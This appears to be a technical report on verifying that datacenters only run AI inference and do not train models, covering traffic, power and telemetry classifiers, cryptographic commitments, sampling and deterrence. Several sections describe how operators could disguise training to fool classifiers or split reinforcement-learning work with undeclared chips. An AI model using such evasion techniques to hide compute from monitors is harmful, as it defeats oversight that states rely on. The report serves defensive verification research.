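# Verifying that datacenters are not training AI: methods, tamper-resistant devices and readiness for worldwide use

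## What training and inference look like inside a datacenter

AI datacenter verification aims to give an outside party, such as a rival government, good reason to believe a claim about what a datacenter's computers are doing. One such claim is that a building full of AI chips (processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks) only runs existing models and trains no new ones. A treaty that paused the development of more capable models but let people keep using current ones would depend on that claim. But most chips that can run a model can also train one, as noted in the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. An outsider therefore usually needs to check more than the type of chip.

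Training and inference are hard to tell apart by walking around a datacenter, because both can use the same racks, cables and cooling. They differ in what the chips write into memory and what they send to one another. Training here means any computation that changes a model's parameters, whether in pretraining (the first long run over a mass of text), later fine-tuning, or the update steps of reinforcement learning. Inference means running a model whose parameters stay fixed.

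### One step of training

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input. Text goes in as tokens, fragments of words that each have a number in the model's vocabulary.

In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of training text through the model's layers, and at every position the model produces a probability for each possible next token. The training text contains the true next token, so the software can compute a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. These numbers form the gradient. Most of the checks that outsiders could make on training traffic rely on the gradient having one entry per parameter.

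A single copy of a large model would take far too long to train, so developers run many copies side by side and give each one different text. Every copy then arrives at a different gradient. The copies exchange their gradients and take the average, and only then does the optimizer, the part of the program that changes parameters, make its update. In the simplest version:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient

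All copies are identical again when the next batch starts. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a guide to the network traffic of language models, says that this exchange happens only once per update, but that the amount of data exchanged is proportional to the size of the model.

Optimizers also take up memory during training. Adam, the usual choice, stores two running averages for every parameter, which a server that only runs the model doesn't need. *SCAPE* (2026), a paper on reducing training traffic, explains that these optimizer states usually need full precision, which means four bytes per number, and that they become a main memory bottleneck. For a model with a trillion parameters, the two averages alone take up 8 terabytes (TB).

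Engineers have some choice in how they arrange the traffic. If each chip holds only a slice of the parameters, the chips must collect the missing slices from one another before the forward pass, and in some systems again before the backward pass. *FCDP* (2026) describes a system that cuts traffic between servers by a third by caching the slices, but it treats the gradient exchange as unavoidable when copies train in parallel. Developers can also spread the layers of one copy over several groups of chips, which then pass activations, the intermediate results between layers, to one another (*Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment*, 2025). Some training methods synchronize much less often, and these are the main threat to any check that relies on this traffic.

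### One inference request

To answer a request, the server first runs all of the prompt's tokens through the model together. At each layer it computes and stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The server then generates the reply one token at a time. The newest token passes through every layer, where the model uses the stored keys and values to help compute probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process until the reply ends. Generating a reply is slower than reading a prompt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, of about 5,000 tokens a second for reading prompts on 16 chips and about 1,000 for writing replies.

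Inference does not change the model's parameters, and copies of the model answering different users do not need to communicate. Afterwards, the server can delete the keys and values or keep them in case the user writes again.

| | Training step | Inference request |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Parameters, optimizer states, a batch of training text | Parameters, the prompt, stored keys and values |
| Writes to memory | Gradient, new optimizer states, new parameters | Keys and values for each token |
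| Puts in storage | Checkpoints (saved parameters and optimizer states) from time to time | Logs; sometimes keys and values for a later turn |
| Sends between copies of the model | A gradient with one number per parameter | Nothing it needs to send |

Training and inference both use forward passes, so an inspector who observed a chip during one would learn little about whether it was training a model. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because it generates large amounts of text by ordinary inference before each update to the model's weights.

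### The layout of an example site

A hypothetical datacenter has 1,000 racks of 72 AI chips each, or 72,000 chips in total. It serves a model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so the parameters take up 1 TB.

Each chip has its own fast memory beside it, and data moves between the two at terabytes per second. A few chips share a server with an ordinary processor and network cards, and a stack of servers makes a rack. High-speed links connect the chips within a server, or across a whole rack in the newest designs, so that software can treat them as one machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a speed of 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for one generation of NVLink, Nvidia's version of these links. At the example site, all 72 chips in a rack share such links, and each rack holds a full copy of the model.

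Two networks extend beyond the rack. The backend network connects racks to each other. Based on the InfiniBand equipment in the same guide, it runs at about 50 GB/s per chip, or 3.6 TB/s for a rack of 72 chips. The frontend network is slower and carries prompts, replies and files between the racks, the storage systems and the outside world. Engineers also call the backend "east-west" and the frontend "north-south". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device to monitor such links, uses both pairs of names. The storage systems hold model files, training data, checkpoints and logs.

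### Why gradients are large and text is small

Suppose the operator of the example site trains its model with one copy per rack. Gradients are usually sent at two bytes per number, so each rack must send at least 2 TB and receive at least 2 TB after every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, consider 10 seconds a reasonable order of magnitude for the step time, which works out to 200 GB/s in each direction. The backend can carry this traffic, but the exchange still takes time. In a worked example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, with a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, it adds 0.69 seconds to each second of computation.

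Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the inference throughput of current hardware on a large model at about 10,000 tokens per second per chip or lower. A token fits in two bytes, so the same rack of 72 chips would produce or consume at most about 1.4 megabytes per second during inference, about 140,000 times less than the training traffic. One gradient is as large as a trillion tokens of text, and the rack would need 16 days at full speed to process that many.

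Other estimates give a gap of similar or greater size. Scher and Thiergart used published details of Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers trained it with 128 chips per copy and 6.2 seconds per step. They calculated 131 GB/s of gradients in each direction and 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s) of tokens, a factor of 1.5 million before any compression of either. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between servers and saw about 1 GB/s during training and about 10 KB/s during inference. Their cluster had only two servers with two chips each, far fewer than 72,000 chips. Still, gradients, unlike tokens, grow with the model, so there is no obvious reason for the gap to close at larger scale as long as developers train in the standard way.

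Some legitimate inference traffic is also large. Loading the model into a rack moves the full terabyte, which is why both training and inference began with a spike in the measurements. A model's internal data are also much larger than the text they represent. Between its layers, Llama 3.1 405B represents each token by 16,384 numbers, or 32 KB at two bytes each. An operator who splits a model across racks, or moves stored keys and values between racks, will need far more bandwidth than sending text alone would require.

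### The two parties and their tools

The operator, called the "prover" in the technical literature, owns and runs the datacenter. The inspecting party, or "verifier", demands evidence. Neither trusts the other, because the operator might train in secret and the inspecting party might use its access to steal parameters, code or customers' data. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* asks designers to assume that both are hostile states with the best hackers in the world. The operator therefore can't give the inspecting party full access, and most proposals borrow from cryptography to let the operator prove specific claims without revealing all its data.

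The simplest of these tools is the hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. The operator hands over the hash of a terabyte of parameters, keeps the parameters private, and cannot swap in others later without a mismatch. If an outsider could guess the contents, as with a short prompt, the operator mixes in a secret random number before hashing. In Cankaya's design, the operator stores the records of what passed over the network and gives the inspecting party only signed hashes of them. The inspecting party later picks a random few records to examine. Hashes can expose changes made to a record after the operator committed to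 it, but a record that was false from the start will still match its hash.

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. The holder signs with that key, anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if the message is later changed. A chip with a private key locked inside it can sign reports about itself, but those reports are reliable only while the key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart, writing about chips that report their location, warn that whoever extracted the key could fake the location. Someone with the key could fake a report about the chip's workload in the same way.

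Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor that can produce a signed report of which code they have loaded. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI, describes how some AI chips already offer this and proposes extending it to a whole datacenter, together with tamper-evident cameras. The proposal is attractive because the hardware exists, but Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial hardware vendor to resist foreign governments or its own.

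Zero-knowledge proofs do not rely on the vendor. They prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could prove that a certain reply came from running the model it committed to in March on a certain prompt, while keeping the parameters secret. These proofs require a lot of extra computation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, found that such cryptographic methods add too much overhead for checking rules on large training runs, and Cankaya still lists zero-knowledge proofs as a plan B that might replace other methods once the technology matures.

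### How the field got here

The literature starts with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), which examined how AI developers could go beyond statements of ethical principle. It proposed that they make verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. Two of its ten recommendations, to build security features into AI chips and to measure precisely how much computing power a project uses, lead fairly directly to the subject of this report. However, the paper deals mostly with claims about safety, privacy and fairness, and leaves arms control to an appendix.

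In 2023, Shavit proposed a way for one state to check whether another was following rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally log snapshots of the parameters in their memory. The proposal's weak point, which Shavit acknowledged, was that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments might be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them.

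In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart asked how to show that known chips are not doing a large training run. They judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research, but argued that physical access, such as letting in an inspector with a camera, could often substitute for the missing technology. Broader surveys came out in the summer of 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) described six layers of verification, including on-chip functions, network taps (devices that copy the traffic on a link for recording or checking), analog sensors and personnel measures. It found taps much easier to fit between servers than between individual chips, where bandwidths are higher and designs less open. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also outlined workable approaches, and argued that early research could make later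 agreements possible by lowering their cost and security risks. The UN's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) went further, saying that inspectors can verify now or soon whether computing power is allocated to training or inference. That seems optimistic, given that Scher and Thiergart had judged most methods unready seven months earlier.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved to devices that could be added to existing datacenters. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommended an inference-only retrofit as the first demonstration. The later system overview calls for existing parts and deployment in weeks or months, and the *Fingerprinting* paper aims at sites of 100,000 chips or more. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot with taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. The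 startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to break the safeguards and publishes both its failures and its successes. Much of the literature comes from MIRI staff or projects they supervised, so papers that agree may not be independent of each other.

### Four kinds of evidence

Inspectors can use outside signals, chip reports, physical restrictions and recorded work. Outside signals include power draw, heat and the volume of traffic on a cable. Measuring them reveals few secrets, but an operator who controls the workload can manipulate many of them. Chip reports are signed statements from the hardware about the code it has loaded, and they are only as trustworthy as the protection around the signing key. Physical restrictions make large-scale training very slow, for instance by removing or throttling the links that carry gradients, and inspectors don't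 need to see the operator's code to use them.

The most thorough check is to re-run recorded work. Taps or similar devices make a fixed record of what enters and leaves the servers, and a separate machine re-runs a random sample to see whether the declared model produces the recorded output. The difficulty is getting both sides to trust that machine. The prompts, replies and parameters must all be loaded onto it, so the operator must believe that it will not leak them, and the inspecting party must believe that its results are correct.

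## Deciding what must be proved and how certain the proof must be

The claim "this datacenter is not training AI" is too vague for an inspector to check. A treaty would have to specify in advance whether, for example, an operator may fine-tune a model overnight for a customer, or a safety team may run a million test questions on a model still in development. The rule chosen also determines how much inspectors get to see. A record of chip-hours might be enough to check a permissive rule, but checking a strict one may require knowing what individual customers typed.

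### Four rules, from coarse to fine

The coarsest rule bans any training run above a compute threshold. Negotiators would state the threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. Scher and Thiergart describe using a ledger as evidence of compliance. The operator registers what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator must then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

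At the example site, the ledger would need to account for nearly all chip-hours. The 72,000 chips provide 631 million chip-hours a year. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second in training, the whole site would take 16 days to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in a 2023 US executive order. If inspectors verified 95% of a year's chip-hours, the unexplained 5% would still allow a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The operator could also spread one run over several sites, so inspectors have to combine the ledgers from all of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with only 5,000 chips might matter.

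Under a ban on all training at a named site, a single update to a model's parameters is a violation, so inspectors can judge each building separately without adding up computation across sites. They can also use the physical difference between gradients and text, and may never need to learn which model the operator is running.

An approved-model rule requires that knowledge. The operator commits to the parameters of each model on an agreed list, and the evidence must show that a listed model produced the outputs that left the racks. This usually means recomputing some of the recorded work. The rule also discourages training, because a newly trained model isn't on the list and the operator can't legally run it on any monitored chip. Cankaya would also list scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. This seems sensible, since a better scaffold can make a model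 more capable without changing its parameters.

The most fine-grained rule allows only approved uses. Cankaya's examples of uses that states might ban include covert influence campaigns, fraud, and help with biological or chemical weapons for people who are not on an approved list. Checking this rule requires the text itself and software that can judge its purpose. Cankaya admits that purpose is hard to define in a program and that an operator may be able to game any single test. He proposes keeping the records so that better software can recheck them later, but this means storing customers' conversations for as long as inspectors may ask for them.

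Besides these four rules, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers regular risk tests, disclosure of training compute, limits on military models, and proof that a country that promised to share its best model is serving that model. It argues that most of the work is the same in each case, because inspectors must establish which models, data and code the chips used, and can then run whatever test the rule requires.

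### Whether totals are enough

Cankaya, writing in June 2026, expects verification based on totals to fail, because inspectors who know only how many FLOP went into a model, or what share of a site's computing went to training, learn very little about which models the operator ran or for what purpose. He therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify every forward pass. He argues that the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for forbidden work, and that a system able to detect this would also detect unapproved models and secret training. This holds only if the system recomputes recorded work to explain the network traffic.

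Small errors in measuring totals can also hide a large amount of training. One percent of the example site is 720 chips. If those chips trained all year, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Inspectors who could measure the training share only to within two percentage points would not notice.

There is still a good case for simple rules. Scher and Thiergart knew that a compute threshold was a stand-in for what they cared about. They would have preferred to allow development only with an approved safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but thought the field understood AI safety too poorly to discuss such a rule properly. A compute threshold can be broken down into things people can check. Simple rules also expose fewer of the operator's secrets, and the UN brief's optimism was about basic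 quantities of this kind. But a simple rule can miss its purpose, and Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may one day have to focus on inference or on the training that follows pretraining.

Separating the rule from the evidence for it resolves much of this disagreement. Cankaya shows that coarse evidence can't support the coarse rule "no training at this site" against a determined cheat, but that is hardly an objection to the rule itself. He also asks whether identifying every forward pass is "trying too much". It may well be for a site that only has to prove it isn't training, provided that physical limits on the network turn out to work.

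### Work that falls between training and inference

Defining training as any change to a model's parameters settles most hard cases, though not always as a negotiator would want.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful behavior more likely. Generating attempts is inference, so a site that did only that would obey a ban on training there, even if it sent every attempt to another building for the updates. A threshold rule could count the attempts toward the total of the run that uses them. An approved-model rule would cover them without extra wording, because developers normally generate attempts with the latest version of the model in training, which is no longer on the list after one update. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on checks that governments could introduce at short notice,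 notes that developers currently switch to the latest version every few minutes but could probably wait for hours.

Fine-tuning counts as training, however small the job. A threshold rule would permit nearly all fine-tuning, including jobs that remove a model's safeguards. Some methods train a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged. The rule should treat the add-on as part of the model, or the operator could claim that nothing had changed. The cleanest arrangement is probably to fine-tune at separate sites with their own rules and admit the result to the inference site as a new model with its own commitment.

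Synthetic data is text that one model writes so that developers can train another on it. No measurement of the chips can distinguish generating this data from replying to a customer, because the computation is the same and only the later use of the text differs. A rule could permit synthetic data and control the sites where training would take place, but those controls would not cover undeclared sites. Alternatively, a rule could ban the production of training data, but inspectors would then have to read the text and guess its purpose.

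Evaluation means running a fixed model on test questions and scoring the answers, so it is inference too. It looks much like reinforcement learning without the parameter update. Cankaya suggests that under an approved-model rule, models might have to pass standard tests to be listed, but an unlisted model would not be allowed to run the tests. A provisional listing would solve this by letting the operator run a new model on a fixed number of chips for a fixed time, after committing to its parameters.

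Drafters should also avoid defining training by its method. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* mentions evolution-style approaches that may not use gradients. A rule written about parameters would cover these approaches, unlike one written about gradients.

### How undeclared compute sets the target

Even perfect verification at every known site would not cover undeclared compute, meaning AI chips that the inspecting party does not know about or cannot monitor. So at some point, stricter verification at the monitored sites is no longer worthwhile.

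Let u be the undeclared share of all computing power, and let S be the factor by which verification slows training on monitored chips. If a cheat uses everything for training, the capacity that remains, as a fraction of what was there before the agreement, is

remaining capacity = u + (1 − u) / S

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that follows a successful slowdown year by year to 2040, puts the optimistic end of its range for u at 0.1% of world compute. *Introducing Plan A* says governments could track 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5%. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses 5% as a working assumption. These rough numbers depend heavily on how well governments can trace chips already sold. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that many members of the scenario's team had different intuitions.

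| Undeclared share | Remaining capacity if S = 20 | S = 100 | S = 1,000 | Training on monitored chips impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1.5% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

If 0.1% of chips are undeclared, a slowdown of about 1,000-fold makes the monitored chips as useful to a cheat as the undeclared ones, and any further slowdown can at most halve the cheat's total capacity. If 5% are undeclared, the two groups are equally useful at a 19-fold slowdown, and going from 100-fold to 1,000-fold reduces the remaining capacity only from 6.0% to 5.1%. At the example site, a 1,000-fold slowdown would leave the training power of 72 chips, or one rack, while a 19-fold slowdown would leave that of about 3,800 chips.

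The undeclared share of chips should be calculated for each party as well as for the world. Suppose one state owns a tenth of the world's AI chips and all of the undeclared 0.1%. Then 1% of its chips are undeclared, and the break-even slowdown for that state falls from 1,000 to about 100.

A more serious weakness of the formula is that it assumes monitored and undeclared chips can only train separately. In reinforcement learning, they could divide the work. The essay warns that if monitored chips secretly generated the model's attempts at tasks and the undeclared 5% used them to update the model, training might continue at close to its former efficiency. Slowing gradient exchange at the monitored site would barely help. The essay proposes, among other remedies, that inspectors account for more than 95% of the computation on monitored chips. The operator would then have less than 5% left for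 secret attempts, so it would gain little over generating them on the undeclared chips. By the same logic, if only 0.1% of compute were undeclared, inspectors would want to account for about 99.9%. This target is much harder to meet than slowing training a thousandfold, because it also limits secret inference.

### How many records inspectors must check

Rechecking all the work of 72,000 chips could take a second site of similar size, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of the operator's records is false. A randomly chosen record is then sound with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen records are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

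P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 95% confidence, inspectors need (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of records checked and p is the upper limit on the share that are false. When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n. So 1,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that at most 0.30% of records are false, and 3,000 give 0.10%. This means that if the false share had been higher than the limit, inspectors would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a false record. The probability that the operator is honest also depends on how much the inspecting party suspected it beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

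The formula does not include the size of the datacenter. If 0.30% of records are false, each random draw has a 0.30% chance of hitting one, whether the operator keeps a million records or a billion. But the number of false records that could remain undetected grows with the site. If the example site kept 100 million records a day and inspectors checked 1,000 and found none false, up to 300,000 false ones could still be among the rest. If only one record were false, inspectors would have to check 95 million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

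Sampling therefore works far better for some rules than for others. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, so a secret run should falsify many records, while a forbidden use might take only one conversation. Similarly, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats a rule about 90% of a model's training data as verifiable but does not claim the same for a rule about 100% of it.

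The arithmetic needs several conditions:

- **Inspectors choose at random, and the operator can't predict the choice.** Otherwise it could keep the predictable records clean.
- **The operator has fixed the records beforehand.** It must hand over its commitments before it learns which records inspectors want, or it could write a suitable record on request.
- **A check always finds the fault.** If it finds only half of the false records, inspectors need twice as many checks. If some kind of cheating passes every check, no number is enough.
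- **The records cover everything the chips did, in portions of similar size.** Work that nobody recorded can't turn up in a sample, and a few huge records could hide a lot of work from inspectors who give every record the same chance.

If these conditions hold, 59 clean checks are enough to show that no more than 5% of the recorded work is false, and about 3,000 are enough to meet the 0.1% target. The number of checks is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Making sure that the records are complete will probably be harder.

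The inspecting party also has to decide what period a sample covers. If the operator falsified 10% of the records on one day of a month, 0.33% of the month's records would be false, and a monthly sample of 1,000 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of that size could easily miss a shorter or smaller violation.

### When a good chance of detection is enough

If an operator is afraid of getting caught, inspectors can deter cheating without making it impossible. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) gives a cryptographic model of such a party, who will break the rules of a shared computation only if others are unlikely to notice. Earlier work had mostly assumed either people who follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or people who will do anything at all. Protocols that guard only against the first group provide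 weak security, and those that guard against the second were too inefficient for most practical purposes.

Their definition uses a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor, ε. If a party follows a strategy that succeeds in cheating with probability q, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × q. The required detection rate depends on q because someone who cheats only one time in a hundred can't get caught more often than that. In one of their protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a program and the other opens all but one to check them. The parties also split each input bit into shares. With three copies and three shares per bit, ε is 1/2, and with ten of each it is about 9/10. Greater certainty takes more work, and users can choose the level they want.

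Cankaya applies the idea to datacenters and turns it into a simple inequality. Deterrence holds when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

To deter cheating, the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but ten times the gain if the chance is 10%. Repeated checks can raise the odds, since a 10% chance of detection every month becomes 72% over a year if each month's check is independent of the others.

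Detection deters less if a cheat who gets caught can keep the gain, which Aumann and Lindell compare to letting caught bank robbers keep the money. In their strongest definition, a detected cheat learns nothing. If the gain is lost on detection, a 95% chance of detection deters cheating even when the additional penalty is only about a twentieth of the gain. But a state that has finished training a model will probably keep a copy of the parameters, whatever inspectors find afterwards. The example site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 16 days, so a monthly check might come too late.

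The model also assumes that the operator cares about exposure. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from one more training run might accept any penalty or expel the inspectors. Cankaya adds that an attacker can practice in secret on a copy of the verification system and then try only what has worked reliably there, so the real chance of detection could be much lower than the inspecting party thinks. He still considers such an attack hard to carry out, because it would have to get through every layer of defense at once.

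### The price of false alarms

In Aumann and Lindell's definition, honest parties announce cheating only when someone has cheated. Datacenter checks do not guarantee this, because a mismatch between a record and its recomputation could come from cheating, a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory, or faulty checking software. Cankaya points out that the checks lose their deterrent effect if operators can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation.

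Honest errors also make cheating harder to detect. Suppose that 0.1% of honest records fail the check. A sample of 1,000 will contain one failure on average, so inspectors can't raise the alarm at the first one. If they wait for four failures, they will falsely accuse an honest operator about 2% of the time, and they will catch an operator who falsifies 0.30% of its records only 57% of the time. If honest records never failed, inspectors could act on a single failure and would catch that same operator 95% of the time. To catch it 96% of the time while keeping false accusations below 1%, they would need 4,000 checks and an alarm at ten failures.

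Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce several false alarms daily. Each alarm that leads to an investigation may force the operator to reveal more information, and a deliberately triggered fault can leak one bit to the inspecting party even without an investigation. He therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on a maximum fault rate, to test the system for its typical false alarms before relying on it, and to settle on a procedure for investigating mismatches that ends by attributing each one to error or malice.

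## Telling training from inference by power, chip telemetry and traffic volume

The easiest way to look for forbidden training is to measure how the hardware behaves, without inspecting prompts, parameters or code. Chips draw power, fill memory and use the network differently during training than during inference, and software can learn to recognize the difference. Researchers call this workload classification. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Governing Through the Cloud* as a way for cloud companies to check on their largest customers. They learned from interviews that these companies often already collected the necessary data to keep their services running well. A rival state's datacenter is harder to check, because the equipment's owner may be the one cheating.

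### Why the signals differ

In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about one per second. Scher and Thiergart quote the developers of Llama 3.1 405B, who saw sudden swings of tens of megawatts across the datacenter. Inference servers have no shared rhythm, because users send requests at random times and the software keeps adding new requests to the batch and removing finished ones. Their power use still varies, because processing a prompt draws more power than generating a reply.

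Total energy use is less informative than how power draw varies over time. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) regard this as a constraint that no cheat can avoid, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. But an inspector who doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed can't apply it directly, because training on a million tokens may use the same energy as inference on three million. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise expect energy totals to give a rough estimate of a site's computation, which may reveal only large violations.

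Chip utilization (how busy the processing units are) should stay fairly constant during a big training run, but rise and fall with demand during inference. A snapshot can mislead, however, because the part of inference that reads the prompt can work a chip as hard as training does. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training setups, nearly all of them inference, on one type of chip. In 35% of the setups, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training.

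Training also stores gradients and optimizer states, so memory use tends to climb at the start of a run and then level off. Rahman and Tajdari use this climb as a clue that a chip is training. Temperature follows power with a delay, and chips lower their clock rates when they run too hot or draw too much power. Temperature and clock rate probably add little to a good power reading, though they might help expose a false one.

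Training and inference differ most in the traffic between racks, because gradients are much larger than text and come in bursts after each step. Heim and colleagues add that a training run exchanges little data with the internet, unlike a service with users. Training methods that synchronize less often would make traffic a weaker sign of training.

### Fitting a classifier to a site

Inspectors would start by running known workloads on some of the site's racks, including training and inference under heavy load, and labeling the recorded signals by workload. MIRI expects such samples to make external monitoring much more effective. The inspectors should choose the workloads, because the operator could supply unrepresentative ones.

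Software then cuts the recordings into short windows and calculates features of each one, such as the average power, how much it varies and whether it repeats at a regular interval. Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 features per window. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees that each sort the window by a series of yes-or-no questions. It first decides whether the workload is AI, then whether it is training. The second step leaves out absolute levels of power and memory, so that the classifier doesn't just learn to recognize particular models.

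The classifier must then be tested on runs it hasn't seen. Windows from the same run must not be split between the fitting data and the test data, because the classifier could then score well by recognizing the run.

The classifier outputs a probability that the chip is training, and inspectors choose the level that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more training but produces more false alarms. Heim and colleagues also propose asking customers to declare what they are running, comparing their declarations with the classifier's results, and investigating further where the results are inconclusive.

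### Results on real chips and in simulation

Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that distinguished AI workloads of ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. That is a different task from telling training from inference, and nobody was trying to disguise the workloads. Heim and colleagues also warned that researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if false alarms went to a regulator.

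Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could tell training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide. They took the readings once a second over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

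An operator can alter these signals by rearranging its work, though this usually slows the work down. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs this way, alternating over five rounds between inventing disguises and refitting the classifier. The classifier then detected every disguise it had been fitted on. For families of disguise that they had held back, accuracy averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including attacks that exploited knowledge of the classifier, but it was only 42.6% in the worst family. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguises that spread training over several chips. This is encouraging, since large models need many chips, but the biggest machine in the tests had only eight.

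Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The most useful sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip is mostly moving data to and from memory and the signal briefly drops. However, the inference recordings only covered models reading prompts. Writing replies also depends heavily on memory speed, so a server that writes replies all day might look more like training than this test suggests.

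Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded training under four disguises, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after fitting it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised that last figure to 98% or more, but they wrote the rule after seeing how the disguise worked, so the result is weaker evidence about new disguises.

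Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single meter for the whole site could detect training. The rhythm of a training run drifts when chips overheat or links get congested, so they used a sonar method that tracks a drifting frequency. With at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of windows. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

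These results come entirely from simulated power data, and some of the assumptions don't fit the example site. In the simulation, one job took up nine-tenths of the peak AI power, so the results don't apply to a site where a few racks train among hundreds that serve users. The detector looked for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but Scher and Thiergart give 6.2 seconds per step for Llama 3.1 405B. Inspectors could presumably search a wider range, but they might get more false alarms, especially since other machinery with a regular cycle can already set off the detector.

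In small training tests, the best disguise against the site meter required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result. The top of that range is a 3.7-fold slowdown, far below the 19-fold break-even point if 5% of chips are undeclared. This slowdown is too small to deter cheating, so classification has to detect it.

### False alarms at the example site

Suppose the site is entirely honest and inspectors apply Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% false-alarm rate to every chip. There are 2,880 windows of 30 seconds in a day, so 72,000 chips produce 207 million windows and 6.3 million false alarms. Measuring larger units over longer periods brings the number down:

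| What inspectors measure | Time window | False-alarm rate | Checks per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip | 30 seconds | 3.06% | 207 million | 6.3 million |
| Every rack | 30 seconds | 3.06% | 2.9 million | 88,000 |
| Every rack | 5 minutes | 1% | 288,000 | 2,880 |
| Whole site | 5 minutes | 1% | 288 | 3 |
| Whole site | 1 day | 0.1% | 1 | 1 every 1,000 days |

The rack figures assume that rates from single chips and simulated sites would carry over to racks, which may not be true.

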